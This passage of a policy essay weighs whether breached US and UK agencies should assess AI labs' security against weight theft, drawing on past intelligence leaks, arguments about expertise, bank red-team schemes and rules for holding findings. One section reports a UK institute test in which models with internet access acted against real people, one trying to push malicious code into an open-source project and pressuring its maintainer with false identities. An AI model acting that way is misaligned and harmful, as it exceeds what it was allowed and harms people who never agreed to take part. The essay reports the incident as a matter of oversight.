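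Ladish also gives a reason to distrust labs as judges of their own security. He guessed that reaching level 5 might cost a company about a third of its budget, which would put it behind any rival that didn't try. A lab's managers would be under great pressure to decide that cheaper security was good enough. The CIA's hacking unit made a similar choice when it put building tools ahead of securing DevLAN, even though it had no commercial competitors.

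### CAISSI and the White House

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, has no publicly known breach like these, but its independence is in question. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

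The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute has also been serving as its acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

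Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a report that three of the centre's senior staff were to move to the White House, and that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. One of the two was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some people think the closer connection could bring the centre more money and influence, and it might also help the centre get information from the intelligence agencies.

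None of this shows that anyone has changed a finding, but a lab that failed an assessment could now appeal to the centre's new managers, and outsiders might never know. Labs on bad terms with the White House would also have reason to worry. In March the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, though Just Security reports that CAISSI and others tested Mythos anyway.

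### The UK institute's test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is better funded and still publishes, but one of its tests went badly wrong in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it was testing seven models on practice networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and had the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off to see the most the models could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases it had depended on people being vigilant.

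AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. The alert came from general monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In some runs it had set the task up wrongly, so that the task appeared to the model to be impossible within the rules.

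This counts seriously against AISI as a tester, because its test put outsiders at risk who had never agreed to take part. The Shadow Brokers' releases also harmed outsiders, but only after someone had stolen the NSA's tools, whereas AISI created the danger by running the test. A lab would want firm limits on any assessor's AI agent operating near its weights.

AISI handled the aftermath well. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others affected. It also published an account of its own mistakes without waiting for a court case or a leak. It said it planned to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carry out an independent review, and it published a further investigation of its own in October.

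CAISI and AISI are best known for testing models. Neither has published an assessment of whether a lab could stop a hostile state from stealing its weights, so their suitability for that job is mostly untested.

### Who has a clean record?

None of the candidates with long experience of defending valuable secrets has a clean record. CAISSI comes closest to having one, but it is small and young, and it has probably had less worth stealing than the NSA or Microsoft. The same goes for any new firm set up to assess labs.

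The public also learned of these failures in very different ways:

| Incident | Who brought it to light | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA tools | The Shadow Brokers | August 2016, possibly years after the loss |
| CIA tools, 2016 | WikiLeaks | Almost a year after the theft |
| FireEye's tools, 2020 | FireEye | About two weeks after the first alert |
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | The New York Times | More than a year later |
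| Google's documents, 2022 to 2023 | US prosecutors | March 2024, about three months after Google questioned Ding |
| Access to Mythos, 2026 | Bloomberg | Two weeks after it began |
| UK test, 2026 | AISI | Within weeks |

Disclosure rules explain some of the differences. A US stock-market rule that took effect in December 2023 gave listed companies four business days to report a serious breach after deciding that investors would care about it. OpenAI was privately held in 2023, so no such rule would have applied to it. State data-breach laws mostly protect personal information, and a lab can lose its most valuable research without losing any personal data.

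Even California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as passed, requires developers to report the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report the theft if a state stole the weights and used them quietly. Thallam (2026) suggests in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could require labs to report incidents. He blames the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments that long-standing security standards would have prevented.

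Secrecy on both sides makes the records hard to compare. Agencies can classify their breaches and may not detect others, so their true record is probably worse than the public one. But few companies face the kind of scrutiny that agencies get from inspectors general and congressional committees. No AI lab has published anything like the audit that found unlocked server racks at the NSA, and the public knows roughly where OpenAI and Anthropic stand on RAND's scale only because two people spoke to the Financial Times.

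Counting known breaches would therefore favour the assessors that outsiders have examined least and those that disclose least about their failures. AISI, for example, would have looked better if it had not disclosed its July failure. A lab comparing assessors could ask each for its own breach reports and outside audits, in confidence if necessary, and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

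## What a breach does and does not prove about an assessor

Critics usually present the five breaches as a single record of failure, but the cases differ a good deal:

| Case | Who failed | Proposed as an assessor? | Who got in | Who brought it to light | Earlier warnings | Roles it bears on most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snowden | NSA | Yes | Insider | Snowden, through reporters | Manning's leak in 2010 | Custodian, judge |
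| OPM | A civilian human-resources office | No | Outsiders with a contractor's login | A contractor's engineer | Auditors' reports since 2007 | Custodian, judge |
| Shadow Brokers | NSA | Yes | Unknown | The Shadow Brokers | Snowden's leak | Custodian, tester (partly in the NSA's favour) |
| Vault 7 | CIA | Rarely | Insider | WikiLeaks | Leaks at other agencies, Schulte's earlier misuse of access | Judge, custodian |
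| SolarWinds | Nine federal agencies, while CISA and the NSA missed the intruders | The NSA is, most victims aren't | Outsiders (Russia's SVR) | FireEye | GAO's 2016 audit of EINSTEIN | Custodian, standard-setter (partly in the NSA's favour) |

In every case, someone other than the agency's own employees exposed the theft, which counts against the agencies as custodians. The warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because auditors warn large organisations about many things and people mostly remember the warnings that came true.

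### "The government" is several bodies

OPM's loss of 22 million people's files reflects on the NSA only as far as the two agencies shared staff, rules or management. The objection that the government therefore has no business judging anyone else's security depends on treating the two as one assessor, but only two of the five thefts were from the NSA.

Supporters make the same mistake in reverse when they credit "the government" with the combined know-how of the NSA and the clearance system, as Aschenbrenner does in Situational Awareness. Grouping the agencies is more reasonable when the job is keeping secrets, because they share files.

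The critics' argument is soundest when it draws conclusions about the same role in which the agency failed. Reason's *The CIA Can't Protect Its Own Hacking Tools* argues from Vault 7 and the Shadow Brokers that the government could not protect a secret way around encryption. This is a fair inference from one failure to keep secrets to another. The article also says that government security plans tend to be long checklists that work only if everyone follows them perfectly, so staff cut corners. The CIA's experience gives some support to this argument about standards. Neither point implies that the CIA's hackers are bad at hacking.

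### Does poor defence imply poor testing?

A breached agency is not necessarily a poor tester, because defending a network and attacking one depend on abilities that overlap less than one might expect. A test team can be a handful of very skilled people, whereas defence depends on budgets and on thousands of employees following dull rules every day.

An agency can also fail to take a precaution it understands. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee noted a recent finding by the CIA's inspector general that the agency had not yet introduced multi-factor login for ordinary or privileged users. The gap affected both its main office network and the systems its operational units ran. The CIA's hackers surely knew what multi-factor login was for, so the cause was not a lack of expertise.

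An agency's own breach is somewhat stronger evidence against its credibility when its role is to judge whether a lab's defences will hold, because that involves predicting how the lab's staff will behave after the inspectors leave. An agency that let its own staff share administrator passwords for years may be too optimistic about this, although it may also have learned from the experience.

### When hypocrisy matters

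Logic textbooks usually treat a charge of hypocrisy as a fallacy. If a father who smokes tells his son not to, the father's habit doesn't make smoking any less bad for the son. In *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (2008), the philosopher Scott Aikin uses this example but argues that such charges are often indirectly relevant. They can show that a speaker is insincere or incompetent, and therefore a poor authority, or that the advice is too hard to follow.

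Aikin's conditions for the charge are that the speaker's circumstances resemble those of the people being advised, and that the failure be habitual, fairly recent and in the same area of competence. The NSA meets some of these conditions. Like a lab, it has to stop both spies and its own staff from copying very valuable files, and the thefts by Snowden, Martin and Pho look more like a habit than a lapse. But those thefts are now about a decade old or older, and there is little public evidence from later years. They also concern how the NSA defends its own secrets, which is a different area of competence from testing.

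Aikin considers the objection that listeners can judge a speaker's argument and ignore the speaker. He answers that incompetent or insincere speakers may cherry-pick their evidence. That worry is fair, but much smaller when the listener can check the evidence. If testers tell a lab that they copied its weights through a particular server, the lab can examine the server, and the testers' own record hardly matters. But if officials tell the lab that it is secure and that their reasons are classified, the lab has to rely on their authority. An agency's breaches are therefore a stronger reason to doubt it when it passes a lab than when it fails one.

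The hardest version of the charge for a standard-setter to answer is that no one can follow its advice. The NSA has money, legal powers and strong motives, so if it can't keep to its own rules, a lab might reasonably doubt that anyone can. Aikin calls one reply to such arguments "tu quoque judo". Critics attack Al Gore for flying while he campaigns against carbon emissions, but if someone so motivated can't avoid flying, that suggests the problem is as serious as he says. The NSA could likewise argue that its losses prove how dangerous insiders are. This argument would support its warnings but wouldn't make it a better judge, and it is weak in Snowden's case, because a few cheap controls would have stopped him.

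An assessor can also lose trust it deserves because of hypocrisy. *The relevance of sustainable laboratory practices*, a review of ways to make laboratories greener, cites research in which people found climate scientists with small carbon footprints more credible, though a scientist's flights have no effect on whether the temperature records are right. The bank regulator OCC got less cooperation after its email breach, and a breached agency might similarly get less cooperation from labs even if its findings were accurate.

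### What counts as a track record

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record. He thinks the best evidence may be the record, meaning how often the expert has correctly answered questions of the same kind.

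Most of the facts in the table are not a record of how accurate an agency's assessments were. Snowden's theft shows how the NSA managed its own computers, but it doesn't show how often the NSA was right when it called somebody's network secure.

Goldman also asks how laypeople could check a record of answers they couldn't judge when they were given. His solution is that laypeople can check some of them later. In 2001 few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, laypeople can infer that the astronomer knows something they don't.

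This solution only partly works for security verdicts. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that people can observe insecurity but not security. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but a year without one proves little, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, which didn't show that the password was safe. Likewise, if an assessor says that a lab is secure, no later observation will confirm it.

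A breach can refute the claim that a set of measures is sufficient, as the theft from DevLAN did for the CIA's requirements, but no observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary, since that would require finding a system that lacked the measure and was definitely secure. Snowden's clearance and polygraph were not enough to stop him, but his case doesn't prove that they are useless. Herley worries that lists of measures only get longer, with no systematic way to rank the measures. A lab that adopted an agency's standard might inherit expensive rules that nobody could show to be pointless.

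Attack tests at least produce results that people can check. Similarly, *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to propose that claims about security should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do.

A few official verdicts can now be checked, and most of the bad ones came from bodies judging themselves. The CIA accredited its own DevLAN. In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of its 40 repairs after Snowden, which the Department of Defense Inspector General later found too generous. By contrast, OPM's inspector general was largely right about OPM, as GAO was about EINSTEIN and the Cyber Safety Review Board was about Microsoft. This small sample probably favours the outside bodies, because people tend to forget auditors whose warnings came to nothing.

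Self-interest would help explain the pattern. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations but 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may exist because companies chose to fund more promising drugs, but the gap is large. An agency judging its own network has at least as much reason as a drug company to want a good result.

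Goldman's layperson resembles the public more than a lab. A lab's security team knows enough to compare an agency's judgement with its own on questions the team understands, then decide how far to trust the agency on the rest, which the public usually can't do. Goldman calls this method direct calibration, a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher.

### A weak defender or a strong attacker

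Both sides can cite the same breach because an attack's success depends on the attacker's skill relative to the defender's. The defence may have been poor enough for an ordinary attacker to get through, or it may have been good and the attacker exceptional, and the breach alone doesn't show which.

If Aschenbrenner is right that the OPM theft took formidable hackers, a realistic test needs people with similar skills, and few organisations outside a first-rate intelligence service have them. The breach would then be a reason to hire the NSA. A critic would point instead to the missing smart cards.

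How a breach happened helps show whether the defender was weak or the attacker was strong. Snowden's case is mostly evidence of a weak defender, because the methods the House Intelligence Committee described were simple. So is the OPM breach, because the intruder got in with a contractor's login. SolarWinds, which nearly every security company missed, is the best evidence of a strong attacker. Vault 7 falls between the two, since Schulte knew the network well but also benefited from very loose controls. Nobody can say which explanation fits the Shadow Brokers case, because how the material got out is unknown.

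One case in five therefore gives good support to the claim that only a peer could imitate the attacker. This is a problem for supporters, but the alternative is a little awkward for critics too. If the defences failed because they were weak, that counts heavily against the agencies as custodians, but it also means that ordinary measures would have prevented much of the damage. A competent private firm could check whether a lab has those measures.

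### An illustrative calculation

A breach should lower confidence in an assessor only to the extent that poor assessors suffer breaches more often than good ones. Nobody has measured this difference, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose someone is 70% confident that an assessor is good, as if it had been picked at random from 700 good assessors and 300 poor ones. Suppose also that 90% of good assessors and 95% of poor ones suffer a public breach at some point, because every organization with valuable secrets attracts capable attackers. Finally, suppose that 30% of good assessors and 70% of poor ones fail to fix serious problems found in audits.

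| Evidence | Good assessors | Poor assessors | Share that are good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A public breach | 700 × 0.90 = 630 | 300 × 0.95 = 285 | 630 ÷ 915 = about 69% |
| Audit findings left unrepaired | 700 × 0.30 = 210 | 300 × 0.70 = 210 | 210 ÷ 420 = 50% |

The breach lowers confidence by about one percentage point, while the unrepaired findings lower it by 20 points. On these numbers, a breach is nearly worthless as evidence because good and poor assessors suffer breaches almost equally often. Together, the two would bring confidence to about 49%, provided that among assessors of the same quality, those with a breach are no more or less likely to have unrepaired findings.

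Government Executive (2017) mentioned the NSA's loss of its hacking tools and the audit of its post-Snowden repairs in the same sentence, and a reader could easily give them equal weight. If the assumptions above are even roughly right, the audit deserves far more weight than the loss.

Several things would change the result:

- **The breach rate among good assessors.** If only half of them suffered a public breach, one breach would lower confidence to 55%.
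- **The kind of breach.** A theft that a few cheap controls would have stopped should be much rarer among good assessors, so it should count for more than one by an exceptional attacker.
- **The role.** A good custodian should suffer fewer breaches than a good tester might. If 40% of good custodians and 95% of poor ones did, confidence would fall to about 50%.
- **The number of breaches.** Two independent breaches at the original rates would leave confidence at 68%, and even five would leave it at 64%.

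Independence matters for the last of these. Goldman uses the same kind of calculation to show that a second expert adds no evidence if they would agree with the first whether or not the first was right. Reason and Senator Wyden both based their criticism of the CIA on the same released excerpt, so they count as one source on DevLAN. The thefts by Snowden, Martin and Pho may likewise share a cause, the NSA's weak controls on what staff could carry out of the building. If so, they are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be.

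### Hidden failures and hidden successes

Nobody can replace the invented breach rates with real ones, because most of the necessary data isn't public. Five known breaches would be a far better record against 5,000 serious attempts than against 10. The agencies publish no usable count of the state attacks they have repelled, and they may not know the number themselves, since a failed attempt can look like ordinary noise.

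The count of failures is incomplete too. In three of the five cases, the public learned of the theft because Snowden, the Shadow Brokers or WikiLeaks published material from it. A spy would have kept quiet, as the CIA's task force recognised, so the known cases probably under-represent spies, who are the bigger worry for a lab. Aschenbrenner says the unknown software flaws that state hackers find take seven years on average to detect. If thefts stay hidden for about as long, much of what states have stolen since 2019 would still be unknown.

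Undetected theft also weakens the more reliable half of Herley's argument. He assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so an insecure lab could have its weights stolen and still appear to have had a year without a breach.

Secrecy hides an agency's successes as well as its failures. It may have caught spies on its own staff or correctly told another department that a system was unsafe, and outsiders would seldom hear of it. These hidden successes make the agency's public record look worse than it is, but there is no reason to assume that they cancel out the hidden failures, which make it look better. Supporters also cannot ask the public to count successes it cannot check.

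Secrecy could reverse the first result in the calculation. Suppose poor assessors are so bad at noticing theft that only 80% have a *public* breach, against 90% of good ones. A public breach would then slightly raise confidence that an assessor is good, from 70% to 72%. This is a reason to give some credit to an organisation that finds and reports its own breach, as FireEye did. The NSA and the CIA earn little of that credit, because others announced their losses.

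### The critics' best reply

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still point out that accreditation is a kind of assessment, and that it failed at the CIA. The agency both protected and assessed DevLAN badly, so the distinction between the two jobs does not defend it here. Outsiders can rarely check a favourable verdict, but they can check this one because WikiLeaks published proof that it was wrong.

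The task force wrote that other CIA systems also lacked appropriate security, which makes the reply stronger than it would be if DevLAN were a single lapse. The task force didn't say how many of those systems were accredited, though officials had presumably approved at least some.

Blaming the CIA's weak requirements instead of its inspectors would do little to reassure a lab. The better defence is that the CIA was judging its own network. If 10% of good judges and 40% of poor ones would approve a network as lax as DevLAN, confidence that the CIA is a good judge would fall from 70% to 37%, a larger drop than any other evidence in the illustration would cause. But if good judges are much more lenient with their own organisation and 30% of them would approve such a network, confidence would fall only to 64%.

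How strong the reply is therefore depends on how much of the failure came from the agencies assessing their own security. A record of intelligence agencies judging private companies' defences against foreign states would help settle this, but very little of any such record is public.

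## Ways of assessing labs that allow for the agencies' record

A lab that took the breaches seriously would still want the agencies' testers, or at least their knowledge of foreign intelligence services, but would leave as little information as possible in the agencies' files. Banks in Britain and the EU already undergo tests that work roughly this way.

### How regulators test British banks

British financial regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014. Private companies attack a bank's live systems, imitating the attackers most likely to target it, while the regulator oversees. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* puts the average length at 9 to 12 months and divides a test into four phases:

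1. **Setting up (about 6 weeks).** The regulator tells the bank which services it wants tested. The bank forms a small control group, the only staff who know about the test, and hires an intelligence company and a testing company from an approved list.
2. **Intelligence (about 10 weeks).** The intelligence company studies the bank as an attacker would and writes attack scenarios. It has to consider insiders and suppliers as well as outside hackers.
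3. **Attack (about 14 weeks).** The testers try to carry out the scenarios. If they get stuck, the control group can help them to the next stage, so that the test also covers the inner defences. The group can halt the test if it might damage something.
4. **Closure (about 4 weeks).** There is no pass mark. The bank writes a repair plan, and the regulator follows its progress for another 6 to 12 months or longer.

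The bank and the companies it hires hold the full reports. Before the regulator gets a copy, the bank removes staff names, server names, network addresses and other technical evidence. This rule is somewhat flexible. The web edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* tells banks to share documents "unredacted (unless otherwise required)", and the regulators' standard contract terms let them ask for drafts and supporting material. Even so, a thief who broke into the regulator would normally learn what kind of attack had worked against a bank without learning which server to attack.

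The scheme also guards against flattering results. Testers must tell the regulator if a bank keeps a weak system out of the test, warns its security staff about the test or presses for a better report. An AI lab's managers would have commercial reasons to do all three.

Until 2023 the regulators shared the overall results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which 469 tactics succeeded, an average of 36 per test. Testers found unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets and on open file shares, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. Some firms' monitoring was too poorly tuned to detect data leaving. The same group of firms had rated their own threat intelligence above target in every area. Both results can be true, since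 a firm can know about attackers and still fail to stop them, but a lab's high opinion of its own security team shouldn't count for much.

The published results don't give the share of tests in which the attackers reached their final target, so outsiders can't tell whether British banks are getting harder to break into. The weaknesses found are also mostly ordinary, which shows that private testers can find what a competent criminal would. That would be useful at a lab near level 3.

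### TIBER-EU and CHECK

The EU's equivalent is TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank published in 2018 and national authorities run. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo this kind of test, normally at least every three years. The test starts with a general report on who is attacking the country's financial sector. TIBER-EU recommends offering this report to the national intelligence agency for comments and, ideally, validation. An intelligence company then writes a second report about the firm being tested. Testers attack the firm for at least 12 weeks, then review the attack with its defenders.

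The EU has no single list of approved testers, but testers must meet legal requirements on skill, reputation and insurance. The bank keeps the detailed findings and gives the authority a summary and a repair plan. The authority then attests that the test followed the rules, but does not certify that the bank is secure. Given the DevLAN breach, it seems sensible to limit an official certificate in this way.

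The intelligence agency's role in TIBER-EU is worth copying for AI labs. The agency contributes what it knows about attackers but doesn't need to know any particular bank's weaknesses, so a theft of its files wouldn't expose them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, plays a similar role in CBEST. It sends banks warnings from sources they can't get elsewhere and comments on the anonymised results.

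The NCSC also runs CHECK, a scheme in which it uses its deep knowledge of hacking to approve the private companies that test government systems and critical infrastructure, but does not do the testing itself. The testers need security clearances and recognised qualifications. The client hires the company and receives the report, although the NCSC may see some reports when it reviews a company's work. The NCSC publishes the list of approved companies but not their findings, so the public cannot judge the scheme by its results.

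None of these schemes would transfer to American labs unchanged. Banks take part because regulators can require them to, and no US agency can order a lab to be tested. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could oversee tests, but it would need more independence from the White House than it seems to have. Private testers would also struggle to imitate the operations that define SL5. The CBEST guide says that testers have less time than real attackers and must obey the law, and that physical attacks may be out of scope.

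### Weights and findings in the agency's hands

Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access to unreleased models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but it doesn't define those requirements. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, the safeguards for model weights and trade secrets would come later.

The administration has since settled at least some of them in private. It finalised its framework for the reviews in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking who had access to it (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). Most of what is known comes from people briefed on White House meetings, who told Axios that the government would limit staff access to the models, store them in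 high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them (*Scoop*, 2026).

Those are good rules, and DevLAN lacked logs of this kind. But the published accounts mention no limit on copying, no date for deleting a model and no duty to tell a company about a breach. The order gives the government up to 30 days of access before a model goes to other partners, but does not cover what happens to copies afterwards. The framework may deal with all this, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process receive the details. A lab may also be able to negotiate, because Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes reviews under "agreed-upon security terms".

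If the government stores the weights themselves, each participating lab has one more copy to worry about. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives a list, taken from the 2024 RAND report, of ways attackers get in, including through extra, less secure copies of data. Nextgov reported that the NSA wants access to all the models. If that access came to mean holding all the weights, one thief at the agency could take several companies' models at once.

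A lab can have its security tested without handing over any weights. It can put a file of random numbers, as large as the real weights, on the same kind of server and see whether the testers can get it out. Measuring what a model can do is harder to arrange, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and the agency may not want to run it on a lab's computers, while the lab would rather not send its weights to the agency. Special hardware could in principle run the model at the agency while keeping the weights encrypted and out of the agency staff's reach. Nevo wants the government to fund research on such hardware, so it probably isn't ready to withstand an attack by a highly capable state.

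The findings need protection too. Testers could write the full report on the lab's own computers and take away only a summary, much as the regulator in CBEST receives a stripped-down version. The agency might want more detail so that it could check repairs and compare labs. The lab could then insist that a second person approve each copy and that the agency delete the detail by a date tied to the repair. A deletion rule would have reduced the number of files OPM lost, which included files on people it had investigated as long ago as 2000. But a lab can't verify that an agency has deleted something, so it is safer if the agency never takes the detail away.

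The agency could also divide the information it keeps among its staff, as the CIA's task force recommended for hacking tools. But staff who see only part of it could miss how attackers might combine small weaknesses. CISA's team, for example, got from an unpatched web server to an agency's most sensitive machines partly through an old password file. Somebody therefore has to consider all the weaknesses together, and that person could read the full report at the lab.

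Requiring an agency to tell the lab about a breach doesn't guarantee a prompt warning. The CIA didn't know about its loss for almost a year, and the NSA reportedly kept quiet for a long time about a breach it suspected. The requirement should therefore apply as soon as the agency suspects a breach, even if it hasn't confirmed one.

The lab could also plant a false finding in the agency's copy of the report, such as the address and password of a server that exists only to record visitors. Anyone who tried to log in would almost certainly have seen the report. A careful thief might avoid the trap, but the lab would no longer depend entirely on the agency to notice a theft.

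### Auditing the assessor

If a lab has to open its network to an agency, it can reasonably ask that someone inspect the agency. The US government already has inspectors general and the GAO to do this, but their findings often have no consequences. For example, OPM's managers kept unauthorised systems running, and the NSA declared repairs complete when they weren't.

An agreement with the labs could penalize an agency for leaving serious security flaws unfixed. If auditors found such a flaw in the system that held the labs' reports, and the agency missed the deadline for fixing it, the agency would have to delete the reports. Its testers could then work only on the labs' premises until the auditors had confirmed the repair themselves. This would stop the agency from storing reports, which it was doing badly, while still letting the labs use its testers.

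Congress created a similar incentive for accounting firms in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Government-backed inspectors review the firms and can publish their criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if it fails to fix the problems within 12 months. If the NSA were inspected this way, the inspectors might have to send findings about problems it hadn't fixed in time to Congress and the labs instead of publishing them, since many would be classified.

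Nothing like this exists in the current policy. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the order gives GAO no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Inspectors general also have less job security than they did. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. Auditors could test a lab's controls on dummy files if an agency objected that they would be another group with access to the lab's secrets.

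### The main proposals

In 2025 RAND published a study of how the government could strengthen the labs' security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American schemes that enforce security standards, in industries including nuclear power and chemicals, and interviewed experts. They set out four options:

| Option | Who would run it | Who would check the labs | Expected security |
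| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Government inspectors and penetration testers | High |
| Approval for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Outside assessors | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Outside auditors | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | The labs | Mostly the labs, with some access to government testers | Low |

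The last column is the researchers' judgement, not a measurement. They also expect compulsory standards to burden the industry most, and they don't name one option as best for every case. No intelligence agency runs any of the four options. The NSA could still lend its testers to a Commerce institute that wrote the standards and judged the results, and this arrangement would suit the agencies' breach record fairly well. But the researchers scored the options only on security, compliance and burden. They didn't score the harm from a breach of the assessor, and compulsory inspections would give the government more of the labs' secrets to protect.

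Nevo's plan relies much more on the agencies. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" tests of strategically important AI systems, using zero-days, physical break-ins, deception and insiders' login details. Labs would have to fix critical findings quickly. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't replicate advanced state techniques. These tests are the best use of the agencies' skills, and the repair rule addresses a recurring problem for government red teams, whose findings aren't always fixed promptly.

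Nevo's plan is also the one most exposed to the agencies' weaknesses. Four tests a year at several labs would produce a large and very sensitive archive, and two of the three agencies have suffered the thefts described above. Nevo doesn't say who would keep the findings or for how long. The custody rules discussed earlier could be added without changing the rest of the plan.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by Just Security on 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If they are right, a lab shouldn't be the final judge of its own defences, but it doesn't follow that an intelligence agency should be. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that civilian, defence and intelligence agencies jointly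 set hazard levels and the safeguards for each, and that independent examiners inside the companies check the safeguards. The examiners could leave most of their files at the companies, so a breach at an agency would expose less.

Hickok mainly objects that the NSA's director has the final say on whether a model crosses a threshold the agency helped to set, using a test that outsiders can't see. The "determination" that the order gives the director may cover only the threshold and not each model, but nobody else has an obvious power to overrule the agency. Hickok accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. The NSA's defenders could add that whoever wrote a technical threshold best understands how to apply it.

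The complaint concerns models, but it would be stronger if the NSA judged labs' security in the same way. The CIA approved DevLAN against requirements it had written itself, and didn't notice that they were too weak. If one body wrote the standard and another decided whether a lab met it, somebody could at least notice that the standard was too weak.

### One test, with the assessor's files stolen

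Suppose a test finds 20 weaknesses in a lab, three of which together form a complete route to the weights. Six weeks later the lab has fixed 12, but those three need new equipment and will take another month. An administrator at one of the bodies involved then copies everything it holds, as Schulte did at the CIA, and gives it to a foreign intelligence service without anyone noticing for a year.

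| Arrangement | Where the theft happens | What the foreign service gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency takes the weights and the full report | The agency | The model, all 20 weaknesses and the agency's hacking tools |
| Agency tests at the lab but keeps the full report | The agency | All 20 weaknesses, 8 of them still open, and the tools |
| Agency tests at the lab and keeps a summary | The agency | The general kinds of weakness, and the tools |
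| CBEST or TIBER-EU | The public authority | The general kinds of weakness and the repair plan |
| CBEST or TIBER-EU | The testing company | All 20 weaknesses, its own tools and perhaps other clients' reports |
| CHECK | The approving agency | Details of the approved testers, and possibly some reports |
| CHECK | The testing company | The same as from a CBEST testing company |

The loss is permanent only in the first arrangement, because a lab can't repair a stolen model. That is a strong reason not to hand over weights for a security test. In the second, the foreign service has about a month to use the route before the lab closes it. Quick repair protects a lab even when nobody detects the theft, so it is more dependable than a promise to report breaches. The protection is incomplete because a full report also describes how the lab's network is laid out, and that information stays useful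 after the repairs. The manuals stolen from OPM were valuable for the same reason.

The third arrangement loses the least of those that use the agency's own testers, but the agency's tools remain at risk, and a tester who became a spy could describe the route from memory. The agency would also have less detail if it later had to judge the lab, so it might have to send someone back to read the full report.

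Hiring private testers shifts the risk of a breach to the testing companies. A company that tested several labs would collect the same kind of archive as the NSA, probably with fewer people guarding it. Changing testers regularly, as the Bank of England urges, brings in new methods and stops one company from learning everything, but each change also gives another company a record of the lab's weaknesses. The contract would have to require each company to delete its copy.

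A lab could also bring in private testers first, fix the ordinary faults they found, and only then invite the agency to try what private testers can't. The agency's report would probably be shorter, so anyone who stole it would learn less.
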